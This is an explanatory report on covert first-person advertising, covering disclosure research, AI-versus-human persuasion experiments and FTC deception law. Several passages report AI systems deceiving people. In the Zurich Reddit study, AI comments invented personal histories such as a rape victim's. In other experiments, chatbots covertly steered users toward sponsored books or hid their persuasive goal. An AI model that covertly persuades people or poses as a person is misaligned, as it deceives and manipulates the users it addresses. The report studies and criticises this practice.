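*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) breaks the process into steps: a reader recognises that the content is advertising, then understands that its purpose is to sell, and then becomes more critical of it. Friestad and Wright called this a change of meaning. Emma's remark that her mother seems less tired is a sign of affection until the reader thinks about who wrote it, and then a claim about a medicine. Disguising the advertisement prevents this process, because readers who don't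 suspect a seller have no reason to resist.

Researchers usually test this by showing people sponsored content with or without a disclosure. Across the 61 papers in the meta-analysis, disclosure helped people understand that the content was meant to sell (.26) and made them slightly more resistant (.11). It also slightly lowered their opinion of the brand (−.11) and their trust in the message or its source (−.13). It had no significant effect on what they intended to do, including whether to buy.

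These effects look weak for a theory that makes disguise so important, perhaps because people can see a label without taking in what it means. Eisend and colleagues found that people who understood the selling purpose thought less of the brand (−.30), while recognising the content as advertising made almost no difference (−.04). Someone who spots the Enzo notification and thinks "advert" may therefore still like the app. The disguise probably matters more to viewers who would otherwise realise that the whole family scene exists to promote the app. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a later meta-analysis, found that results vary a good deal between studies.

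Van Laer, Feiereisen and Visconti (2019), in *Storytelling in the digital era*, pooled 64 articles and found that absorption was more closely tied to persuasion when a story was commercial (.45) than when it was not (.29), which seems to contradict the model. They think audiences are used to advertisements that make arguments, and so don't expect a story to be selling anything. They also cite earlier research in which narrative advertisements persuaded people less as the commercial intent became more obvious. The finding therefore fits the model if audiences hadn't noticed that the stories were selling something.

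The link was also stronger for stories by ordinary users than for professional ones (.40 against .29), and for people alone than for people in company (.37 against .27). A confessional advertisement on someone's phone is commercial, looks like an ordinary user's work, and is usually seen alone. The three differences shouldn't be added together, though, because the meta-analysis examined them separately and a paid post only imitates an amateur's story.

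### What the confession may add

Neither theory is specifically about secrets. People may also trust someone who tells them something private, and they may believe an admission that makes the speaker look bad, since the speaker seems to have little reason to invent it.

The idea about private stories has some indirect support. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) reports an experiment in which AI-written stories grounded in personal experience won more respect and trust than those dominated by opinion. Stories that mixed the two won more respect but not more trust. However, the experiment compared experience with opinion, so it doesn't show that revealing a secret adds anything.

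The idea about damaging admissions remains a guess for these advertisements, and its weakness is that the narrators admit nothing that hurts the seller. The WellWithHer woman admits to hiding her injections from her sister, which is embarrassing for her but says nothing bad about the app. In the Tea video, the wife admits that she misjudged her husband, and the product corrects her mistake. A customer speaking against the seller's interest would mention the price, the side effects or a month without results. A confession that embarrasses only an invented or paid narrator is no evidence of honesty.

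### Testing AI against human writers

Researchers have mostly tested AI on advertisements, appeals and arguments, so their results apply to confessions only indirectly.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) offers the most relevant comparison for advertising. It compared advertisements made with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, with the work of human experts. In the first study, 400 people judged advertisements tailored to personality traits. They preferred the AI versions 51.1% of the time and the human ones 48.9%, a difference small enough to be chance. In the second, 800 people judged advertisements based on authority, consensus, reasoning or scarcity, and chose the AI versions 59.1% of the time. The figure was 62.5% for appeals to consensus, which suggest that other people already approve and are the closest of the four to a testimonial.

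The participants said which advertisement they preferred but did not spend money. Those who correctly identified an advertisement as AI-made were 21.2 percentage points less likely to choose it, though participants still chose the AI advertisements more often overall. Being recognised as AI-made would probably hurt a confession more, because viewers would also lose their reason to believe that the events happened. In the civic experiment, several participants were upset to learn that AI had written the stories, although people who encountered such stories in a real civic project mostly accepted them.

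*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments that used small amounts of real money. The 658 participants in the first and 642 in the second each read six short posts from cancer charities and could split a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts. Students trained in behavioural science wrote the rest in the first experiment, and members of the public, who were offered a bonus for raising the most, wrote them in the second. In both experiments, the AI posts raised slightly more money and readers rated them as more persuasive. Neither group of human writers did this for a living, so a seller who can afford a good copywriter might see no gain from using AI.

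People can also be moved by an AI-written story without acting on it. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), parents in the United States read AI-written letters about climate change, written as if from the future. Personalised, emotional letters increased readers' empathy, but the researchers found no consistent evidence that the letters changed behaviour. Shares and tearful comments are therefore a poor guide to whether a confession sells anything.

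### The r/changemyview experiment

People on the Reddit forum r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. They award a "delta" to a comment that shifts their view. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI-written comments there between November 2024 and March 2025. Some of the comments claimed invented personal histories, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

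In the study described in a draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the AI saw only the post. For personalised replies, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. For the third kind, the researchers trained a model on comments that had earned deltas, so that it would write in the forum's style. Each time, the software drafted 16 replies and another model picked one through a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed the comments for harmful content.

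The AI's personalised replies earned a delta in 18% of cases, its generic replies in 17% and its replies in the forum's style in 9%. Human comments had earned one just under 3% of the time, so the AI's rate was roughly three to six times as high.

The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers disclosed it, and they told the forum's members in April 2025. "We think this was wrong," they wrote in a notice quoted in Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", as Ho (2025) reported in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The team then dropped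 the study, as The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports. The results remain in a draft that doesn't name its authors.

The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it left out posts that were later deleted. If people who found the replies unconvincing were more likely to delete their posts, the rates are too high. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8%, but the comment count may include follow-ups in the same conversation, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the draft's figures.

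The setting also differs greatly from advertising, because members of r/changemyview ask strangers to persuade them and expect every direct reply to try, while a confessional advertisement depends on readers not expecting persuasion. Posters give up nothing by awarding a delta, and they often award one for a good argument with no story in it. The draft doesn't separate the comments with invented histories from the others, so readers can't tell from it whether the pretence helped.

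The human baseline is low partly because it covers everyone who replied, however carelessly. But the AI's generic replies also had a higher success rate than about 96% of the forum's most successful regulars. This is good evidence that AI can argue well in writing, but weaker evidence on whether it can pass as a member of a community. The AI replies trained to sound like the forum did worst.

### More persuasive, or only cheaper

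The experiments suggest that AI can write short persuasive texts about as well as people, and sometimes better. None of them compared sales from human and AI confessions for the same product, so the claim that AI makes these stories more persuasive is still untested.

The case that AI makes confessional ads cheaper is much stronger. Meguellati and colleagues put the cost of each extra AI advertisement at close to zero, and Moore's Janie cost a few dollars in credits per video. If an AI confession worked half as well as a human one and cost a tenth as much, the seller would get five times as much persuasion for the money, as long as platforms showed the extra posts to people.

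Low cost can also improve the stories, because sellers can generate many drafts and post the best one. In Zurich, the software wrote 16 replies for each one it posted. If the quality of drafts follows a bell curve and the judge always picks the best, the chosen draft will be about 1.8 standard deviations better than the average one. The real gain is smaller because no judge is that reliable, but few copywriters would write 16 versions of a Reddit comment. Sellers who post many versions of a story and repeat the ones that spread are using the audience to make a similar choice.

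AI also makes it easy to fit a story to each reader. *When a Story Feels Like Mine* (2026) describes software that writes health stories for older adults, told by a fictional person like them. It uses a person's answers about a habit, such as walking, to identify what is holding them back, then chooses a remedy from a list of 36. It writes a story of 300 to 375 words in which the narrator struggles, discovers the remedy and makes some progress. Its instructions rule out clinical, inspirational or overly polished language. To use the same method, an advertiser would only need to replace the remedy with a product.

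So far, though, tailoring has added little. Personalised replies did barely better than generic ones in Zurich, and personalised charity posts gained an advantage in only one of the two experiments. John Caples's rivals and the Miami creator also wrote moving stories without AI. A moderator is therefore more likely to notice AI through the number of similar stories than through the power of any one.

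## How well readers recognise a paid story

In experiments with paid online articles, only 7% to 17% of readers recognised the advertising, even though the articles were labelled. Researchers have run far fewer tests on first-person posts, and the results depend heavily on how they ask the question.

### Labelled articles that pass for news

Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans, of the University of Georgia, published two experiments in the *Journal of Advertising* in 2016. In one, 242 people read two online stories, an ordinary article and a paid one that quoted an executive of an invented company. The paid article carried a label in one of four wordings, at the top, middle or bottom of the page. Seventeen people, or 7%, identified the paid article as advertising, according to the university's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*.

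In the other experiment, the researchers tracked people's eyes as they read. When the label was at the top of the page, 40% of readers looked at it, against 90% when it was in the middle and 60% when it was at the bottom. Only 17% of all readers identified the articles as advertising. If the three groups were about the same size, roughly 63% of readers looked at the label, and at least seven in ten of them did not recognise the article as an advertisement.

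In *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*, Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018) ran a similar test on a representative sample of 800 American adults. They took a real 515-word advertisement for Bank of America, "America's Smartphone Obsession Extends to Online Banking", and placed it in pages from Vox, the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal. Most participants saw one of 24 labelled versions, and 9% of them recognised the article as advertising. About 60 others saw the same text as an ordinary article, with a reporter's byline and a display advertisement in the middle.

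Readers have limited attention for a small label, and many participants also did not notice whose page they were reading. Given a list of five news organisations, 27% of the people who had seen the Vox page chose Vox, and about 40% of those who had seen a newspaper's page chose the right newspaper.

FTC staff studied the problem more closely, with far fewer people. Researchers interviewed 48 participants for *Blurred Lines*, the agency's December 2017 report, according to Manatt's *FTC Tests How Blurred the Ad Lines Are*. Participants saw eight web pages, four with search results and four with native advertising, half on desktop computers and half on smartphones. Some saw the original pages and others saw versions with clearer labels. The researchers combined each person's comments, eye movements, mouse movements and interview answers to decide whether that person had recognised an advertisement.

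Clearer labels raised recognition of paid advertising by 21 percentage points in an FTC study, according to the law firm DWT's *FTC Issues Staff Report on Consumer Recognition of Paid Advertising* (2018). That figure is rough because the study was so small. The researchers also changed the wording, position, colour and borders together, so they could not tell which change had helped. Even with the better labels, many participants missed the native advertisements, especially in publications with a strong journalistic reputation. Others mistook any search result that promoted a business for an advertisement. When it announced the report, the FTC said such simple changes could greatly improve recognition.

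Michelle Amazeen returned to the subject in her book *Content Confusion* (MIT Press, 2025). In Boston University's interview *New Book Asks* (2025), she says that most participants in her many experiments either didn't see the labels or didn't know what they meant. Some readers, for example, don't understand "paid post". When his first results came out, Wojdynski wondered whether people would get better at recognising paid stories as the format became familiar. Amazeen's account suggests that they haven't improved much.

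### How the question changes the score

Researchers who ask "Was this an ad?" hint that it might have been one, which can make readers suspicious of a story they didn't suspect while reading it. People scrolling through a feed get no such hint.

Amazeen and Wojdynski tried to avoid this. They first asked participants to write down what they had been thinking while they looked at the page, and then gave them an unrelated task. After that, they asked whether the page had contained any advertising, and 48% of participants said yes. They then asked where the advertising was and why it seemed like advertising, and two assistants read the answers. People were counted as having recognised the advertisement only if they pointed to the article or the whole page, which gave a figure of 9% instead of 48%.

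Some people also remember labels they never saw. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a political policy, and showed an AI label to only some of them. Among those who saw no label, 29.5% later said they had seen one.

A recognition score is hard to interpret without the false positive rate, the share of genuine stories that readers wrongly call advertising. If 40% of readers call a paid story an advertisement and 30% say the same of a genuine one, readers can barely tell the two apart. In Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment, two of the roughly 60 people who saw the ordinary article, about 3%, thought that all of it was advertising. Among people who saw the vaguest label, "partner content", the recognition rate was 3.4%. Two people are too few for a firm comparison, but that label may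 have been little better than none.

Strict scoring can also miss people who understood that an article was paid for. Amazeen and Wojdynski acknowledge that some participants may have thought "advertising" meant only banners and boxes, and so did not mention an article they knew a bank had paid for.

### What helps readers notice

Readers are least likely to recognise a paid story when its label is vague. In Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment, recognition rose from 3.4% with "partner content" to 9.8% with "sponsored content" and 12.0% with "paid advertisement from" followed by the sponsoring bank's name. Wojdynski and Evans found that readers were seven times more likely to recognise an article as advertising when it was labelled "advertising" or "sponsored content" than when it was labelled "brand voice" or "presented by". Avoiding such euphemisms seems to matter more than choosing between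 "sponsored" and "advertisement", although Amazeen and Wojdynski cite several studies in which many people did not understand that "sponsored" meant paid.

The label's size and colour also affected recognition, which was 5.5% when the label was in small, pale grey type and 11.0% when it was in large type on a red box. Adding the bank's logo seemed to raise recognition from 6.6% to 10.5%, though that difference could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment by Wojdynski, a logo helped some readers but led others to mistake the label itself for a separate display advertisement.

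Wojdynski and Evans found that labels in the middle or at the bottom worked better than labels at the top because more people looked at them. Readers probably start at the headline and skip whatever is above it. The FTC's staff placed their improved labels directly above or to the left of the advertisement, but compared these with labels below it or in the top right-hand corner. Both findings support putting the label where people are already looking. On a carousel like WellWithHer's, the label probably belongs on the pictures, not in the caption, but these studies did not test carousels.

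Younger and better-educated readers were more likely to recognise the advertisement. In Amazeen and Wojdynski's analysis, each additional year of age lowered the odds of recognition by about 3%, so a 30-year age difference cut them by roughly 60%. Each year of education raised the odds by about a third, so four years roughly tripled them. The researchers suggest that younger people read more of their news online and have more practice sorting it. This fits Friestad and Wright's view that people learn about persuasion from experience. But few readers recognised the advertisement overall, and 88% missed it even with the plainest wording.

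### First-person posts

The closest thing to a recognition test on personal posts is a small part of *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?*, a study of Twitter (now X) by Ershov, He and Seiler (2025). They removed disclosures such as #ad from sponsored posts and showed the posts to active Twitter users. 34% could not correctly identify the posts as sponsored, so about two-thirds could, far more than the 9% in the banking experiment.

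The task was also much easier than ordinary reading. Respondents knew to look for sponsorship and, as Ershov and colleagues describe the test, saw only sponsored posts, so answering "sponsored" every time would have earned a perfect score. The posts also came from influencers who had disclosed that they were paid, and Ershov and colleagues think such posts probably sound more commercial than those whose writers hide the payment.

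In their lists of common phrases, "available via" and "limited edition" are among the most frequent in disclosed advertisements, while posts without a disclosure more often contain "last night", "years ago", "feel like" and "oh my god". A confessional advertisement can avoid the commercial phrases. For example, "I hid my GLP-1 from my sister for 6 months" contains nothing that would make it stand out among ordinary posts.

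Trained readers also have difficulty. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2025), three experts sorted 551 Instagram posts that lacked adequate disclosure, all from influencers on a Dutch register. They judged 127 of the posts to be hidden advertisements and were unsure about roughly 10%. Excluding the uncertain posts, the two main experts agreed on 93%, which shows that they read the clues similarly but doesn't confirm that anyone had paid.

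The experts may have relied heavily on whether a post mentioned another account, usually a sign that the influencer had tagged a brand. Such mentions appeared in 94% of the posts that they called hidden advertisements and 13% of those that they called personal. This clue is sensible when an influencer lists the make-up she is wearing, but it does not help when the product appears only as a notification on a crying woman's phone.

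### Advertising inside chatbot answers

Researchers have recently begun to test whether people notice when a chatbot is selling them something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of a book catalogue as sponsored and asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book to receive. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading AI models, which promoted the sponsored books in different ways.

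Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, towards which books. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no steering scored zero.

| How the study promoted the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
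| Chatbot showed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choice would have produced 20% sponsored choices, so search placement barely worked and active persuasion worked very well. The warning and labels roughly doubled detection, but sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. Only 22% of people noticed any steering from the persuading chatbot, and about 80% of them correctly identified the books it had favoured.

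The chatbot that hid its intent sold fewer sponsored books than the one that persuaded openly, but nearly twice as many as the search page. A confessional advertisement probably involves a similar trade-off. A seller who shows the product only in passing may lose some customers who would have responded to a direct pitch, in return for a story that few viewers recognise as an advertisement.

*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) describes an experiment in which 179 people used a chatbot that worked personalised advertising into its answers. Even with a disclosure, 49% of participants noticed no advertisements. People found answers with undisclosed advertising more credible and helpful than answers in the comparison group, but with a disclosure they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. Disliking the practice evidently doesn't help people to spot it. In a survey of 48 people reported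 in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 65% called advertisements in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4% called them acceptable.

In these experiments, the company running the chatbot could have labelled the advertising. The company may not be able to do so when its chatbot repeats a planted Reddit story, because it may not know that someone planted the story.

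### How far the findings apply to confessions

The banking article was in some ways easier to recognise as paid than a confessional advertisement, because it carried a label and was about a service that the sponsor sells. The videos that Indicator found promoting Tea had no label, and WellWithHer's carousel looks like a story about two sisters. The people in the experiments were also assigned a page to read, while people on TikTok can swipe past a post in a few seconds.

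In other ways, social media may make recognition easier. Readers of the New York Times expect articles to be journalism, but many TikTok users know that creators earn money from brands. Viewers can also read other people's comments, or open an account's profile and see that the same wife has told hundreds of stories about discovering an affair. Many commenters noticed that Moore's Janie was AI-generated, but that is different from recognising that a story is paid for, and commenters are not a representative sample of viewers.

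Most people who see one unlabelled confessional advertisement in a feed probably don't recognise it as an advertisement. The share who do is probably closer to the 9% in the banking experiment than to the two-thirds in the Twitter test. This is a judgement based on related evidence. A proper test would mix paid and unpaid confessions, show them in a realistic feed, and ask about them only afterwards.

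### What a noticed label does

The earlier meta-analysis by Eisend and colleagues found that disclosure slightly lowers trust and the opinion of the brand but does not significantly affect what people intend to do. Wojdynski and Evans found that readers who recognised the advertising made more negative judgements. In the banking experiment, these readers rated the publisher's credibility at 3.93 out of 7, compared with 4.46 among those who had not recognised it. They also felt less warmly about advertising, rating it at 34 degrees on a 100-degree scale, compared with 46.

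Amazeen and Wojdynski could randomly assign the labels, but not which readers recognised the advertising. Those who did were younger and better educated, and such people might think less of publishers and advertising anyway. They also felt warmer towards journalism than other readers did, which the researchers had not predicted. Perhaps people who can identify imitation news value real news more.

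Ershov and colleagues cite some studies in which disclosure made influencers seem less trustworthy or lose followers, and others in which it increased engagement for some influencers.

There is less evidence on buying. The most useful comes from the ebook experiment, in which participants could keep the book they had chosen or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the five groups, so the labels did not make people value their choice less. The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about five points in each of the three groups that had used a chatbot designed to persuade them. It fell just as much in the group that had seen warnings and labels throughout, so many of those people had apparently not understood what the labels meant for their own choice.

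Showing people a chatbot's instructions can weaken its influence more than labelling it as AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people's support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale after they talked to the unlabelled chatbot, and by about as much, 13.1 points, when the chatbot had a prominent AI label. Support rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw both the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. This group was more aware of the attempt to persuade them and argued back more, but was not significantly angrier.

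The AI label gave people little new information, since 98% or more in every group realised they were talking to a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore caution that their result doesn't settle whether such labels help in feeds, where viewers may not know who made a post. The conversations were also about politics, and people may care less about being steered towards a book. Still, only the statement of purpose weakened the chatbot's influence, which is a reason not to treat an AI label as a substitute for an ad disclosure.

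### Whether disclosure protects readers or sellers

The case that disclosure protects readers rests on experiments in which clearer notices worked. The FTC's redesigned labels raised recognition by 21 points, and publishing the chatbot's instructions halved its influence. Advertisers also seem to believe that labels work. Amazeen and Wojdynski cite the media scholar Mara Einstein's evidence that publishers toned down their labels after advertisers complained that the advertising was too easy to recognise.

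The same research can also support doubts about labels. Amazeen and Wojdynski recommend conspicuous labels partly because they reduce the advertiser's risk of breaking the rules. Yet 88% of readers missed even the plainest wording, so an advertiser could reduce that risk and still reach an audience that mostly took the article for news. Only readers who recognised the advertisement thought less of the publisher, so it would also lose little. Amazeen says that news organisations make labels tiny, grey them out, or put them to one side where it is unclear what they refer to.

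As sceptics say, the usual small label helps the seller more than it helps most readers. But this is mainly a reason to improve labels, and sceptics overlook the other people who use them, such as moderators. A moderator who sees "paid partnership" on a post knows at once that a seller is involved, whereas Indicator had to trace the Tea creators through their portfolios. Disclosure still depends on what the sponsor chooses to report, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want any duty to disclose persuasive intent to be binding and open to audit.

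### How often the disclosure is missing

In February 2024, the European Commission and consumer authorities in 22 EU countries, Norway and Iceland published a check of 576 influencers' posts. The announcement, reproduced in ICPEN's *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities*, reports that 97% of the influencers posted commercial content but only 20% systematically disclosed it. These are shares of influencers, so they do not mean that 80% of the advertisements were undisclosed. An influencer who labelled most posts but forgot a few would count among the 80%.

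The authorities also found that 38% of influencers did not use the platforms' own tools, such as Instagram's "paid partnership" label, and preferred weaker wording like "collaboration" or "partnership", or simply thanked the brand. Only 34% of profiles showed the disclosure without an extra step such as scrolling or tapping "read more". The authorities marked 358 influencers for further investigation.

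Ershov and colleagues tried to count hidden advertisements. They collected over 100 million Twitter posts from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned one of 268 large brands. Only 773,393 carried a disclosure. They trained software to distinguish the disclosed posts from posts that contained common everyday phrases and none of the most common commercial ones, then ran it on the remaining 97 million posts. The software classified 24% of them as sponsored.

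They then corrected for the software's mistakes. In tests, it had labelled 91.8% of ordinary posts correctly but had also labelled 10.8% of sponsored posts as ordinary. The corrected share of ordinary posts is therefore (76.0 − 10.8) ÷ (91.8 − 10.8), or about 80%, which leaves about 20% as hidden advertising. That is roughly 19 million posts, compared with 773,393 disclosed ones, so about 96% of sponsored posts had no disclosure.

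Nobody saw the contracts, so "sponsored" here means that a post reads like a disclosed advertisement. The ordinary posts used for training were unusually chatty, and posts by real customers excited about a sale may be harder to classify. If the software wrongly flagged 20% of ordinary posts instead of 8.2%, there would be about 5.6 million hidden advertisements and the undisclosed share would still be 88%. The estimate would fall quickly if that error rate came close to 24%, the share of posts the software flagged. Ershov and colleagues' cautious estimate puts the undisclosed share at 82%.

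The share of sponsored posts that the average brand left undisclosed fell only slightly, from 98% in 2014 to 94% in 2021, even as the FTC issued more explicit guidance. In December 2019, the FTC said that disclosures should come at the beginning of a post, but only 9 of the 268 brands sharply changed where they placed them afterwards.

Studies of other platforms also found high rates of non-disclosure. Ershov and colleagues cite a study of posts with affiliate links, which earn the poster a commission. It found that 93% of those on YouTube and 95% of those on Pinterest had no disclosure. Another study found a rate of 88% among 100 American influencers on Instagram. The rates were lower, between 40% and 60%, in a sample of Instagram influencers in Germany, where the rules are strict.

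## When US law treats a story as an advertisement

US law prohibits deception, so a paid story needs a label only if it would deceive people without one, apart from special cases such as the 1912 rule for periodicals. Anyone applying the law therefore has to work out what viewers are likely to believe before deciding what notice the story needed.

### The deception test

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (December 2015) applies a definition of deception from 1983. Under that definition, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who behave reasonably and is material, meaning that it would probably affect what they do about a product. Because it only has to be likely to mislead, the FTC does not have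 to find a customer whom the story actually fooled.

The FTC judges what an advertisement communicates by its "net impression", the overall message of its words, pictures, sound and layout. This matters a great deal for confessional advertisements, which make few direct claims. Nobody in the WellWithHer carousel states that the weeping woman is real or that she uses Enzo, but viewers infer both from a selfie, a sister's message and a reminder on a locked phone.

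The FTC considers a practice deceptive if it misleads a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers, even if most are not misled. The 2015 statement doesn't give a percentage for "significant minority". If Moore's Janie had been selling something, the commenters who recognised her as AI-generated would not have protected the seller as long as a significant minority of the other viewers believed she was real.

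The FTC also presumes that any interpretation the advertiser intended is reasonable. The marketer who said in a webinar that "normal TikTok users" cannot tell paid posts from real ones was describing the impression those posts were meant to give. If a marketer told a creator in a brief to give that impression, the brief would be useful evidence in a Section 5 case.

Materiality is rarely hard to establish. The FTC may presume it, depending on the facts, when a promotional message falsely appears to reflect the independent experience of ordinary consumers, which is close to a description of a confessional advertisement. The FTC also counts a false impression as material if it leads people to watch an advertisement they would have skipped, or to believe it more readily, so it can find materiality even if disclosures hardly change what people intend to buy.

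Section 5 covers only commercial speech. It probably doesn't apply to "Issy Dexan", the AI-generated gymnast who asks Facebook users for hearts, as long as nobody is using her to sell anything, even if many men believe she is real.

### When the format itself deceives

The 2015 statement covers advertisements that mislead people about what they are looking at or who it comes from. The FTC considers such an advertisement deceptive in itself, so the seller of a weight-loss app that works as promised could still break the law by advertising it through a false family scene.

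The FTC has taken this view since at least 1967, when it objected to a newspaper column that described the chefs, cocktails and prices of local restaurants as if an independent critic had written it. The agency recommended printing the word "ADVERTISEMENT" in clear type near the column. It added that an advertisement could copy an article so exactly that the caption would not prevent the deception.

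A 1996 case against a bookseller involved an advertisement closer to a confession. The company mailed an ad that looked like a book review torn from a magazine, with a ripped left edge and part of an unrelated article on the back. Each copy had a small, apparently handwritten sticky note that addressed the recipient by first name and added "Try this. It works! J." The recipient was supposed to think a friend had sent it. Emma's text to her mother about the medicine in the fridge works similarly, except that viewers believe they are reading someone else's message.

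In 2011 the FTC sued companies that advertised weight-loss pills and other products through fake news sites, where a supposed journalist claimed to have tried the product. Some of the sites had "Advertorial" in small print along the top border, but the FTC still alleged that they were deceptive.

Most of the cases the FTC cites on misleading ad formats ended in settlements, so courts have seldom ruled on its view of a particular format. Courts have more often accepted a related principle, the "misleading door opener": a seller who makes the first contact by deception may have broken the law even if the customer learns the truth before buying. In a 1976 case, encyclopedia salespeople got into homes by posing as survey researchers or prize couriers. In a carousel, the first contact is the first picture, so a notice on the third picture or the app's download page comes too late.

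Some advertisements need no notice because people recognise them at once. The FTC's example is a picture of a sports car in a news feed under the headline "Come and Drive [X] today". The FTC also considers what people expect of the medium, so sellers on TikTok could argue that their posts need no notice because many users know that creators earn money there. That argument would be stronger for a creator holding up a bottle and listing its benefits than for a woman crying over her sister's message. The more a post resembles the unpaid posts around it, the more likely it is to need a notice.

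A seller might also argue that a confession is not an advertisement because the product appears only in passing. The FTC's staff guide to native advertising has examples on both sides. If a shoe company pays a fitness magazine for an article about beautiful holiday destinations that promotes none of its shoes, the article is not an advertisement. If a brand pays for video game characters to wear its sunglasses, players probably don't care, and no notice is necessary. But if a paint company pays a television builder to make a video about a wooden deck, and the camera zooms in on the wood stain's label, viewers will probably take that as the builder's recommendation, even if the builder never praises the stain. The video then needs a notice that viewers see before they play it.

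None of the staff's 17 examples involves a phone notification. Enzo's is more like the wood stain than the sunglasses, because its name is legible, its purpose is clear, and it belongs to a woman whose treatment seems to be going well.

### What the Endorsement Guides add

The FTC's Endorsement Guides apply the deception test to messages that seem to come from someone other than the seller. The Guides are published in the Code of Federal Regulations (Title 16, Part 255), but they only interpret existing law, and the FTC tells businesses that they "are not regulations". They carry no penalties of their own. If an advertiser ignores them, the FTC can investigate and then sue under Section 5, where it has to prove that the particular advertisement was deceptive. The separate Consumer Review Rule does carry penalties.

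In 2023, the FTC revised its endorsement Guides to say that an endorser may merely "appear to be" a person, group or institution. In the notice announcing the change, *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), the FTC responded to a commenter who found the wording ambiguous and suggested naming virtual influencers if those were the target. The FTC replied that it also meant to cover people who write fake reviews and organisations that do not exist. The wording follows from the Guides' test, which depends on what consumers believe. If only real people could be endorsers, a seller could escape the Guides by inventing a customer.

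The FTC requires endorsements to reflect the endorser's honest opinions or experience. If an advertisement presents someone as a user of the product, that person must have been a genuine user when they gave the endorsement, and the seller may keep running the advertisement only while it has good reason to believe that they still are. In one FTC example, a radio presenter talks about how much they enjoy making coffee with a certain machine in the morning. If the presenter had used it only once, at the manufacturer's demonstration, the advertisement would be deceptive.

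Even if an endorser really used the product, the endorsement cannot carry a claim that the seller could not make directly. The seller needs proof for what customers imply as well as what they state, and satisfied customers' accounts do not count as scientific evidence. The seller would need proof for Emma's remark about her mother's tiredness if viewers took it as a claim about the product.

People also tend to assume that one customer's results are typical. The FTC tested the notice "Results not typical" and a longer version, and neither did enough to correct this assumption. It wants sellers to state what people generally achieve, and not to choose a flattering average. If a few people's large weight losses raise the mean to 15 pounds while the median is 8, the seller should use the median.

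An advertisement can reword an endorser's story as long as it does not distort the person's view or experience or present the new wording as a quotation. A seller could therefore have a chatbot shorten a real customer's story without breaching the Guides. An advertisement can sometimes use another person's picture too, but this is deceptive if it misrepresents something that matters about the endorser, as when a woman who went from 300 pounds to 250 tells her story beside a photograph of someone who seems to weigh about 100.

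A material connection needs a disclosure when a significant minority of the audience does not understand or expect it, which depends on the setting. The FTC does not require a film star in a television commercial to disclose being paid, since viewers assume it. A doctor who praises an anti-snoring product in a television advertisement need not disclose an ordinary fee either, but should do so when praising the product on social media, where people may expect an independent opinion.

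The disclosure can leave out the amount paid, but it has to convey what kind of connection exists. In another example, an app developer gives a reviewer a 99-cent game and $50. If the reviewer mentions only the free game, the disclosure is inadequate because readers will assume the game was the only compensation.

### Clear and conspicuous

A disclosure counts only if it is "clear and conspicuous", which the FTC defines as difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. It should appear in the same form as the claim it qualifies, so a story told in pictures needs a visible disclosure, a spoken story needs a spoken one, and a video that makes the claim both ways needs both. Online, including on social media, the disclosure should be unavoidable.

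A notice behind a link fails because people can miss it. In one FTC example, an influencer discloses a connection to a manufacturer, but only in the part of the post that appears after tapping "more". People can see the endorsement without tapping, so they can miss the fact that the influencer was paid. The FTC took the example from its case against Teami, a tea company. One commenter on the 2023 revision doubted that making notices unavoidable would benefit consumers, and another wanted more flexibility. The FTC kept the requirement because it believes that an online disclosure cannot work if people can avoid it.

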